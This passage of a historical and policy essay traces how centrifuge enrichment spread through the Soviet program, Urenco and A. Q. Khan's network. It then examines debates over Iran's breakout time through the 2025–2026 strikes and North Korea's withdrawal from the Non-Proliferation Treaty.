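The Soviet Union overcame the problems that the Americans had failed to solve, with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. Max Steenbeck led the centrifuge work, and his colleagues included the Austrian Gernot Zippe. Expectations were low at first, and a returning prisoner told the CIA that one of the Germans had said nobody could expect the method to work on an industrial scale. By the 1950s, however, the Soviet program was highly successful.

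After Zippe's release, the Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington in early 1957 to describe his work. The next year it hired him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia in an unclassified project. His results convinced officials that the centrifuge was a serious option. Union Carbide then set up its own team, which according to Kemp's research had no more than 15 people. Within 15 months they had learned to make centrifuges and were running a linked group of them.

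The most extensive program known to the commission was in West Germany, where universities and companies worked openly on cheaper reactor fuel. Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, and John McCone, the commission's chairman, wanted the Germans and the Dutch to classify the work. Arthur Hartman, an official in the State Department's European bureau, foresaw "terrible problems", above all that secret nuclear research in Germany would look like a weapons program. Karl Carstens of the West German foreign ministry shared this worry and suggested that scientists might restrain themselves voluntarily, which Herter thought weak. McCone expected secrecy to hold only for a while. He also considered flooding the market with cheap American reactor fuel to discourage others from enriching their own.

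American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and found their hosts more willing than expected. Within weeks a trade newsletter had printed details of the confidential talks, and in October the story reached the front pages of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Bonn announced its decision to classify its centrifuge work on 13 October, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. The four governments never put their understanding in writing. Burr notes that the press coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quoted Senator Albert Gore's public warning that weapons-grade material was now within reach "of not just a few but of many nations".

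The agreement protected only later improvements. Charles Sullivan, a State Department adviser, told Congress that it aimed to classify "any further developments". British experts had already pointed out that the published work might be enough to build inefficient machines that could still make weapons material. The Americans guarded the new work closely. Through 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

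Union Carbide's studies give a rough idea of how valuable such secrecy was. In 1960 the company estimated how many years different kinds of countries would need to build a centrifuge plant that could supply a weapons program, and it revised its estimates in 1964.

| Type of country (1960 examples) | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|
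| Highly industrial (Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

By these estimates, secrecy could delay a country with some industry by two or three years. It mattered much more for the least industrial countries, because they could not succeed without outside help.

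### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to develop the centrifuge together, and the following year their national companies founded Urenco to sell enrichment to power companies, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. The work was lawful and commercial, but the three governments kept it secret and had to agree before anyone from a fourth country could see how the machines were built.

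Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) records that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In September 1974, four months after India's test, he wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto offering to help Pakistan. Late that year the Dutch partner assigned him to translate documents on the more advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers.

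Khan stole the technology, but security failures helped him get it. A British government file on the affair, summarized in *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), contains no sign that he took the job to spy. FDO had hired him for less sensitive work, but a misunderstanding led his managers to give him secret papers. They also let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. A security officer had failed to tell the three governments' joint commission about him, which had to approve any foreigner on the project. Officials had also assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge information, although the vetting did not examine whether a person might help another country build a bomb.

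The accounts disagree about when the Dutch should have known. The British file dates the first concerns to 1975, while Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started, because he asked about matters outside his job. Either way, Khan learned much of what he knew by doing work his employer assigned him.

Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976, and it first enriched uranium in April 1978, at Kahuta. The United States failed to persuade Pakistan to put the plant under safeguards and cut off aid in April 1979, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Washington soon stopped pressing the matter because it wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. Khan later claimed that Kahuta was making weapons-grade uranium by 1982. If so, it took him about six years, slightly less than Union Carbide had estimated for a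 country with some industry. Without Khan, Pakistan might have been one of the countries that, according to the 1964 study, could not have managed alone. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not retry him, partly because they could not recover the documents.

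### The network's customers

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering double the number of parts Pakistan needed. American intelligence officials had twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him because they wanted to keep watching him, but Western agencies apparently missed his change from buyer to seller.

Most of what outsiders know about Khan's sales comes from Libya's disclosures and from confessions, and the dates are uncertain. His network supplied Iran from the late 1980s to about 1995. In 1990 he may have offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but Iraq suspected a trap and declined. Deliveries to North Korea probably began around 1997, perhaps in exchange for missile technology, but it is unclear what was delivered. Libya also received its first centrifuges in 1997, and Khan reportedly earned more than $100 million there.

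In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a German ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya renounced its weapons program. Pakistan arrested Khan on 31 January 2004, according to MacCalman (2016). He confessed on television four days later, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. The Pakistani government says he acted alone. Laufer points out that military personnel traveled with him to North Korea, which suggests that some officials may have known.

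### Could the buyers have done it alone?

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help and without buying export-controlled goods. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he and his colleagues studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concludes that the technology was a barrier at first, but that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s because most countries' factories and engineers had improved while the basic machine had stayed the same.

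Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states Kemp surveyed had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a related count of 14 countries that needed only modest staff and equipment. The list includes Italy and Sweden, which never built weapons.

Kemp does not want governments to abolish controls. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, explains that controls still force a country to develop its own machines and find its own mistakes, and can keep it from building the best ones. But on this view controls only buy time, and governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want weapons, such as fear of a neighbor or desire for status. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, reaches a similar view from a more hawkish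 position in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024). He thinks prevention is now mainly a matter of influencing political decisions, but he would still restrict the spread of equipment as far as possible.

The evidence is strong for industrial countries but weaker for "nearly all states". Governments that tried to build centrifuges were probably more confident in their engineers than those that did not, so their success rate may be a poor guide to what others could do. Building some working centrifuges is also easier than running a whole plant in secret.

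Another difficulty for the argument is that Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used foreign designs or parts, and paid heavily for help they supposedly didn't need. One possible explanation is that they misjudged what they were buying. Kemp thinks Iran might have made better progress with a simpler machine than with the ones A. Q. Khan sold it, although Feroz Khan, a historian of Pakistan's program, believes the purchase gave Iran a head start.

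### Tacit knowledge and Libya

Engineers who have built something know things that their drawings leave out. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define this "tacit" knowledge as knowledge that has not been, and perhaps cannot be, put into words, so documents cannot fully pass it on. Michael Dennis applies the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal. He gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented at Berkeley. Its builders published many papers about it, but other laboratories often failed to make one work until they hired somebody who had worked at Berkeley.

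The spread of the centrifuge fits this pattern well. Zippe took the Soviet method to Virginia, and Khan spent more than three years in the Dutch industry before starting work in Pakistan. Members of Congress had touched on the same question in 1960, when they discussed three small centrifuges that Brazil had bought from West Germany. Senator Gore asked whether Brazil really could not copy something it had purchased. Charles Marshall, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification, said it could not, because the machines were hard to make and the Brazilians lacked the knowledge.

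Libya is the usual example of a buyer without that experience. Laufer reports that it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more from 1997, and that in 2000 it ordered parts for another 10,000 of a more advanced type. When it gave up its program at the end of 2003, it still had no working enrichment plant. Pakistan, by contrast, enriched its first uranium less than two years after Khan founded his laboratory.

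Yet Libya is an imperfect test of tacit knowledge, because it never received its full order, and the October 2003 seizure stopped one delivery. Kemp also counts Libya as an exception, but for a different reason. He told MIT News that the hard part today is knowing how to run a research and development program, and that Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held it back. If he is right, a few experienced engineers might not have been enough, because the government could not have organized the work around them.

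Libya's failure is compatible with both explanations, but they have different consequences for policy. If skill is the obstacle, governments should watch experienced people at least as closely as equipment. If institutions are the obstacle, many countries will never face it, and those that do may need a long time to overcome it.

Dennis expects a lack of tacit knowledge to delay a program, not necessarily to stop it, through more early failures and higher costs. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond. That is close to what Kemp says about export controls, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Dennis also points out that skills can become routine. Copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction at first depended on one gifted technician in each laboratory, but later anyone could buy a machine to do it. Centrifuges have not become a product that anyone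 can buy, but better machine tools and published research have probably reduced the skill a newcomer has to rediscover.

### Knowledge that nobody can recall

The centrifuge's history supports the view that neither inspectors nor governments can take back knowledge gained in permitted work. An agreement can require a country to surrender its centrifuges, as Libya did, and inspectors can check that the uranium is where it should be, but engineers keep their know-how, which, as Ford puts it, "cannot be erased from human minds".

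Khan's case supports this less strongly than people often assume, because his access broke the rules and better enforcement would have kept him away from the most sensitive papers. Kemp's cases of independent development are better evidence, since there was no leak to prevent. Engineers in those countries learned by building centrifuges themselves, and by 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed its members to do this under safeguards. Knowledge alone does not make a weapon, and skills fade when people retire or change jobs, but this know-how still reduces the years of warning.

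The 1946 board would have faced some of the same difficulty. Its two lists covered plants, materials and research on explosives, but did not classify what people knew. According to the Department of State text, the board thought it "unwise" to exclude outside experts from the dangerous activities because it believed cooperation would improve security. An authority with enrichment plants and an international staff would therefore have trained people from many nations. Their governments would have had no lawful plants in which to use the training, but a secret centrifuge plant would have been as hard to find under the board's plan as under the treaty.

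The permitted work is growing. China is about to open two more large centrifuge plants and by 2027 should be able to enrich enough fuel for some 110 gigawatts of reactors (Zhang, *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, 2026). In January 2026 the US government awarded three companies $2.7 billion to expand enrichment (Arms Control Today, *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment*, 2026). One planned plant would stand on the site of a former diffusion plant in Paducah, Kentucky. China and the United States already have nuclear weapons, so these plants will not directly bring a new country closer to the bomb. But they will train more people in enrichment, and their owners will have to decide whom to trust with the details, as Urenco's partners did in the 1970s.

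## Breakout time and Iran

Iran got its first centrifuges through A. Q. Khan's network, and governments have argued since 2002 about how close its enrichment plants bring it to a bomb, usually measured as a length of time. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement on Iran's program tried to keep that time at a year or more. By early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put it at about twelve days. Iran had still not built a weapon when Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025.

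### Time to the material and time to a weapon

The word "breakout" has a legal and a technical sense, as the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* explains. Legally, a state breaks out when it abandons its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Technically, it breaks out when it reaches a weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, uses a narrower technical sense and sets it beside two other ways of getting weapons-grade uranium:

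- Breakout means making it as fast as possible in declared plants and hoping to finish before other governments react.
- Sneak-out means making it in secret plants that inspectors do not visit.
- Creep-out means slowly expanding declared plants under inspection, which shortens the last step.

Breakout time is the time a country would need, after deciding to do so, to make enough fissile material for one weapon. For uranium, analysts usually set that amount at 25 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity. Breakout time depends mainly on how many centrifuges the country has, how good they are, and how far it has already enriched its stock. Samore compares estimating it to predicting an athlete's time in a race the athlete has never run.

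Breakout time leaves out weaponization, so it ends well before there is a weapon. For this reason, Greg Thielmann, an American arms control analyst, wanted negotiators to consider "effective breakout" as well, which covers more of the path to a weapon. In June 2020, according to leaked reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), an assessment for Israel's defense minister put Iran six months from having enough nuclear material for a bomb and about two years from having the bomb itself.

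People still confuse the two periods. In May 2026 the news aggregator Particle's *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged* gave a breakout time of nine to twelve months, which included building a usable device. The "twelve days" of 2023 did not include that step, so the difference between the two figures is not in itself evidence of a large setback for Iran.

### How much of the work a fuel plant does

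Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Enrichment removes the others. At 4 percent, the level in power-station fuel, about 170 other atoms remain with those 7. At 20 percent, 28 remain, at 60 percent about 5, and at 90 percent fewer than one. This is a simplification, because some uranium-235 always ends up in the waste, but it shows why most of the effort comes early.

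Specialists measure that effort in a standard unit and can calculate how much of it an operator has already completed at each level. The table compares Samore's shares, and those implied by the Washington Institute's figures, with two calculations from 2026, Holdren's in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* and Goldston's in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*.

| Uranium enriched to | Samore | Washington Institute | Holdren | Goldston |
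|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 percent | 75% (at 4.5 percent) | 63% (at 3.67 percent) | 71% (at 5 percent) | |
| About 20 percent | 90% | 90% | | |
| 60 percent | | | 97% | 99% |

The shares differ partly because the calculations assume different amounts of uranium-235 left in the waste, and because Holdren sets the goal at 93 percent enrichment while the others use 90. These differences hardly affect the conclusion that a plant making ordinary power-station fuel, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows under inspection, does about three-fifths to three-quarters of the work toward weapons-grade uranium.

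A country that only buys fuel owns uranium on which someone else has done most of the enrichment work, but it has no centrifuges to do the rest. The share of work already done is therefore a poor guide to the danger it poses. A country with its own enrichment plant has both the uranium and the centrifuges. The 1946 list had already classed enrichment as dangerous, so the arithmetic is not evidence of a mistake in it.

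### The secret plants and the 2015 agreement

Iran's first attempt at a bomb was a sneak-out. Samore writes that around 1999 Iran's leaders approved the AMAD Plan to produce five nuclear weapons by 2004, one for an underground test and four for missiles. The uranium was to come from a secret plant, now known as Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom.

In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the Mujahedin-e Khalq, published details of secret nuclear experiments and another undeclared enrichment plant, which was under construction at Natanz. After the United States invaded Iraq the next year, Iran declared the experiments, let inspectors into Natanz and suspended most of the plan. It kept Fordow secret until September 2009, when the American, British and French governments revealed it.

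Iran began openly producing low-enriched uranium at Natanz in 2006. In 2009 it began enriching to 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. By 2013 most estimates put its breakout time between one and three months. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, promised an agreement that would extend that time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). The essay predicted that the one-year figure would be his main selling point in Congress.

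In 2015, Iran reached the agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It had to give up its uranium enriched to 20 percent, cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 7,000 kilograms to 300, and enrich no further than 3.67 percent. It kept about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges running at Natanz and stopped enriching at Fordow. It also agreed to redesign an unfinished reactor at Arak that, like India's CIRUS, could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

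In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, explained that breakout time has to be long enough to detect a violation and respond to it. If Iran made no effort to hide, the agency might need two weeks to notice, and its governors another week or two to act. If Iran hid its activities, laboratory samples and follow-up questions could take three months or more. He thought other governments might then have only three or four months to respond. He estimated that breakout time under the deal then being reported in newspapers would be between seven and nine months, less than the official goal.

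The 1946 board had sought the same kind of early warning by forbidding national enrichment. The 2015 agreement allowed enrichment but limited its scale to give about a year's warning. The limit on centrifuges was to loosen after ten years, and Samore expected breakout time to fall back to a couple of months by the fifteenth year.

### From 3.67 to 60 percent

Iran carried out the required reductions. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began exceeding them one at a time in May 2019. It announced each step in advance and offered to reverse them all if the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief.

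Iran took larger steps in 2021. In January it resumed enrichment to 20 percent. In April, after sabotage at Natanz that many observers blamed on Israel, it announced that it would enrich to 60 percent. Levite and Dalton write that Iran's stock of such material had no plausible civilian purpose, and they quote IAEA head Rafael Grossi as saying that no other country without nuclear weapons enriched to such levels.

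In 2023 Colin Kahl of the US Defense Department told Congress that Iran would have needed about 12 months to make one bomb's worth of material in 2018 but now needed "about 12 days", the California broadcaster KEYT reported. A State Department official had said one week in March 2022, and Samore said a few weeks that August. All three estimates were short, but they differed by a factor of about three, which gives some idea of their precision.

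Samore thought Iran was creeping out, adding nuclear capability in small steps under inspection to gain bargaining power without provoking an attack. He did not expect Iran to rush to build a bomb, because inspectors would quickly detect the attempt and Iran would be vulnerable for months before it had a weapon to protect itself. He wrote in 2022 that the strategy had worked so far but would become harder to sustain if negotiations failed.

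Iranian officials began to say publicly how close Iran was to a bomb. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day conflict. According to Murphy (2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the program. Nobody outside Iran knows what became of the country's enriched uranium.

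On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war and again hit nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting died down in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end the war, but Iran's nuclear program was still one of the main obstacles to a settlement, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News October 8, 2026* (2026) carried reports that fighting had continued intermittently for months and that Trump had considered new strikes, then ruled them out until after the American elections in November.

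Negotiators made little progress on the nuclear question. In March Iran's foreign minister offered to dilute its 60 percent enriched uranium, an offer Goldston considered "well worth bargaining for". In November Trump suggested that he did not need a deal.

### What the inspectors can still verify

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. Its report of 13 November 2026, as described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, shows how little it can now check:

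- The agency cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium.
- In the preceding three months its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged.
- It "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material.

These quantities date from just before the 2025 attack and are not a current inventory. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) also points out that being unable to rule out diversion is a gap in control, not proof that Iran has diverted anything.

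On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were to visit the next day, when the bombing began, and they have never inspected the plant. The agency still does not know exactly where it is, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*. Diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels where Iran also stores uranium enriched to 60 percent.

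In September the agency's governors referred Iran to the UN Security Council, over Chinese and Russian objections. Grossi has asked for a gradual return of inspectors, and the four Western powers on the governing board say there is no technical obstacle. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

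*Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a piece in the newsletter Savage Minds that is sympathetic to Tehran, says Iran regards wartime inspections as a way to collect targets for the next attack. That fear is understandable in a country at war, but a government hiding material would give the same reason for objecting to inspections.

The loss of inspections also makes breakout time harder to estimate, because outsiders no longer know the size of Iran's uranium stock or how many of its centrifuges work. Iran Watch, an American website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, estimated after the 2025 strikes that Iran could make weapons-grade uranium in less than a month once it had set up new sites, if it recovered most of the material and some centrifuges. If it recovered little or nothing, it might need several years.

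### Is breakout time a good measure?

Critics questioned the measure long before the inspectors left. The International Crisis Group argued that nearly every country seeking the bomb over the previous three decades had tried to build it in secret, and that a fixation on breakout distracted from this greater risk. American intelligence agencies also thought Iran would more likely use secret plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Heinonen described a mixed route, in which Iran would make low-enriched uranium in a known plant and finish enriching it in a small secret one. Samore replied that foreign spies had penetrated Iran's program so thoroughly that they would probably find such a plant before it started up.

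Another objection is that the calculation leaves out the time needed to build a weapon and counts material for only one bomb. The Arms Control Association argued in its 2020 paper that a government would be unlikely to risk war for a single untested device, and that planning for several would take longer and give others more chance to notice. If so, a short breakout time makes the danger look more immediate than it is.

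Conversely, Lyman (2025) argues in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment* that breakout estimates can make Iran look further from a weapon than it was, because they count the time needed to reach 90 percent enrichment even though uranium at 60 percent is already usable in a weapon. Critics can make both objections because the calculation measures progress toward a standard amount of a standard material, while a government might accept less or require more.

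Breakout time also doesn't measure whether leaders intend to build a weapon. Between 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months, but in June 2020 the US State Department judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association warned that relying on the measure makes a bomb seem inevitable and treats a political decision as a technical problem. Relying on it could also make the time just before Iran had enough material for a bomb look like the last chance to attack.

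Defenders of breakout time accept much of this criticism. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* criticizes the narrow calculation but calls the timelines "usefully quantitative" because negotiators can use them to compare proposals. Outsiders can also observe nuclear material better than any other part of a weapons program. The Arms Control Association says the 2015 agreement aimed to make breakout harder and less attractive, not impossible.

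This seems a fair defense of the figure as a tool for negotiators while inspectors had access to the plants. Negotiators could translate the one-year figure into verifiable limits on centrifuges and uranium, and Iran met those limits for more than three years. The defense is weaker when politicians use the figure to predict when Iran will have a bomb. It fails almost completely without inspectors, since Iran Watch's range after the strikes is too wide to be useful.

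### A line drawn by capability

If a government judges danger by how quickly a country could build a bomb, it may decide to attack before that country has chosen to build one. This is roughly what happened to Iran. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said that enriching uranium to 60 percent made a country "in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state". American intelligence agencies still did not think Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb.

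Iran may also have misjudged where the line was. Samore cited a 2022 report that the United States and Israel had informally agreed to treat 90 percent enrichment or work on the weapon as the trigger for a harsher response. Iran had stopped at 60 percent, and Israel attacked anyway. Israeli leaders may have believed that Iran had started weapons work, or the line may have moved. After 2018, no agreement in force between Iran and its attackers defined how much capability was too much.

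The attacks reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, which was a gain for anyone who wanted more time. They also ended most inspections and may have strengthened the case within Iran for building a bomb, as the Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that military action might do. Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader who suspended the weapons program in 2003, was dead by June 2026 (Al-Monitor described him as "slain"), so his past restraint is no longer much of a guide to Iran's decisions.

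Eslami says Iran built its underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to attack. Those threats may explain why the sites are underground, but they explain less well why Fordow began as a secret plant for a weapons program.

The public evidence that Iranians now want a bomb comes mostly from parliament. In June 2025, 221 of the 223 members present voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. According to the Iranian news agency Mehr, one deputy said in November 2026 that crowds who used to chant that nuclear energy was their right now chanted that a nuclear warhead was their right. Speeches like this are easy to make, and parliament does not control the nuclear program. Levite and Dalton expect that Iran and some other countries might conclude from the war that standing at the nuclear threshold is not enough, while others may decide that approaching it is too risky.

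Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a clearer signal. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security commission of Iran's parliament, said on 23 November that members had drafted withdrawal bills and would pass one urgently once the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry's spokesman said the government had made no such decision and Iran would meet its obligations while it remained a member, the Russian news site Vestnik Kavkaza reported.

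## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every member the right to withdraw, which is why Iranian politicians can threaten to leave. North Korea is the only member that has done so. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it for almost ten years and completed it in January 2003. It kept its reactor, reprocessing plant and used fuel when it left, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

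### How a member may leave

Article X allows a member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests, according to the text on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The member must notify all other members and the UN Security Council three months in advance and describe the events in its notice.

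The negotiators took most of the withdrawal clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) explain that the negotiators added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. George Bunn had been on the American delegation. When Brazil questioned the additions, the Soviet delegate answered that the treaty's effectiveness was bound to depend on the Council's powers to keep the peace. The three months' notice was meant to give the Council time to consult and respond.

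By the IAEA's conversion times, a fully prepared state that already held used fuel or separated plutonium could have weapon parts ready by the end of the three months' notice that Article X requires. Under the treaty, the government already owns its nuclear plants, and Article X does not require it to give anything up when it leaves. Under the 1946 plan, a government that wanted to leave would have had to seize plants belonging to the international authority, which would have been an unmistakable warning.

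### The research reactor and the "laboratory"

The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) divides the North Korean program into two phases. In the first, the Soviet Union helped build a nuclear center at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, with a small research reactor that started up in 1965. IAEA safeguards covered this reactor from 1977. It is the North Korean facility closest to the activities classed as safe in 1946.

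The second phase began in 1979, when North Korea started building its own natural-uranium reactor. It also built plants to process ore and make fuel. The reactor started operating in 1986, and work began on two larger ones of the same general type. Around 1987 North Korea started building a reprocessing plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The second phase was therefore on the dangerous side of the 1946 line from the start.

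North Korea usually described its 1986 reactor by its electrical output of 5 megawatts, although its nominal thermal power was up to 25 megawatts. As with CIRUS, the label described only the reactor's stated purpose. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Yongbyon Reactor and Fuel Cycle* (2014), North Korea adopted the label in the early 1990s, when it was denying that the reactor's plutonium was for weapons.

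North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union required membership before it would supply a nuclear power station. Members have 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea's took effect only in April 1992, more than six years after it joined. KCNA (2003), the state news agency, blamed the delay on the American nuclear weapons then in South Korea, which President George H. W. Bush promised in September 1991 to withdraw. Before the agreement took effect, North Korea ran its own reactor for about six years and separated plutonium with no inspectors present.

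### What inspectors found in 1992

Inspections began in May 1992. North Korea presented some plutonium and the liquid waste from separating it, and said both came from a single round of reprocessing in 1990. The inspectors' samples contradicted this, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium did not match the waste or the declared history of the fuel. North Korea had probably reprocessed more fuel than it admitted. The agency could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, or rule out that some came from the small Soviet reactor.

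Inspecting two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste might have settled the question. Agency officials had briefly visited one of them, a building under military control, and later learned that it had an underground level they had not seen. North Korea refused to let them back, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party, which it identified as the United States. Hans Blix, the agency's head, replied that a military site was not exempt from inspection if the agency had reason to think it relevant. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allows when ordinary inspections are not enough.

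On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It cited the inspection demand and the resumption of joint American and South Korean military exercises, which it called a rehearsal for nuclear war. Blix answered the same day that safeguards would remain in force for the three months of notice. On 1 April the agency's governors found North Korea in non-compliance, and in May the Security Council called on it to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. On 11 June, one day before the notice expired, North Korea agreed with the United States to suspend its withdrawal.

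### The Agreed Framework

Over the following year inspectors could do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that the agency could no longer check the government's claim that it was the original load. If it had been replaced, the earlier load could have been a source of undeclared plutonium. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the American defense secretary had concluded that force was necessary. A visit by former President Jimmy Carter in June defused the crisis, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

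North Korea would freeze its reactors, fuel plant and reprocessing plant, and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for light-water reactors, the usual type in power stations, with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, almost eight times what the three frozen reactors would have produced. Until the first light-water reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The trade was sensible by the criteria of 1946, because it would have replaced plants on the dangerous list with a type the board had treated as marginal, provided that North Korea bought its reactor fuel abroad and did not reprocess it.

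The deal put off the question that had caused the crisis. North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors completely until it was due to receive the key nuclear components, which the builders expected to deliver in mid-2005. The IAEA estimated in 2000 that it needed three to four years to check the original declaration, so the work had to start by about mid-2002. After 17 rounds of talks, North Korea had not even agreed to discuss a program of work. The reactors were also late. The first was due in 2003, but the builders did not pour its first concrete until August 2002. KCNA blamed Washington for the delay and complained that oil deliveries were irregular.

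In October 2002 the American government said that North Korean officials had admitted to a program to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied having one, although A. Q. Khan's network had probably been supplying it since about 1997. The international consortium building the reactors suspended the oil shipments. In December North Korea ended the freeze, cut the agency's seals and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 the *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003) declared that the withdrawal had "automatic and immediate" effect. It denied any intention to make nuclear weapons and promised that nuclear work "at this stage" would serve only peaceful purposes such as electricity.

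*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a study of the case up to 2003, argues that the treaty system worked because it exposed North Korea's violations, even though it could not prevent the withdrawal. This is a fair description of 1992, when laboratory analysis of samples disproved North Korea's declaration. The argument fits 2002 less well, because the evidence of enrichment came from the United States and the IAEA had to ask for details by fax.

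### Was it ever a civilian program?

North Korea's nuclear programme is more likely to have begun peacefully than the country's reputation suggests. In *The Peaceful Origins of North Korea's Nuclear Programme in the Cold War*, Woo (2022) used Soviet archives and North Korean publications to study the years from 1945 to 1965. Woo concludes that the leadership mainly wanted to copy the Soviet Union's industrial use of atomic energy. The country had few physicists, and Woo found no public evidence that its leader, Kim Il Sung, was actively pursuing a bomb. However, North Korea's archives remain closed, so the lack of evidence is less conclusive than it would be for a country with open archives.

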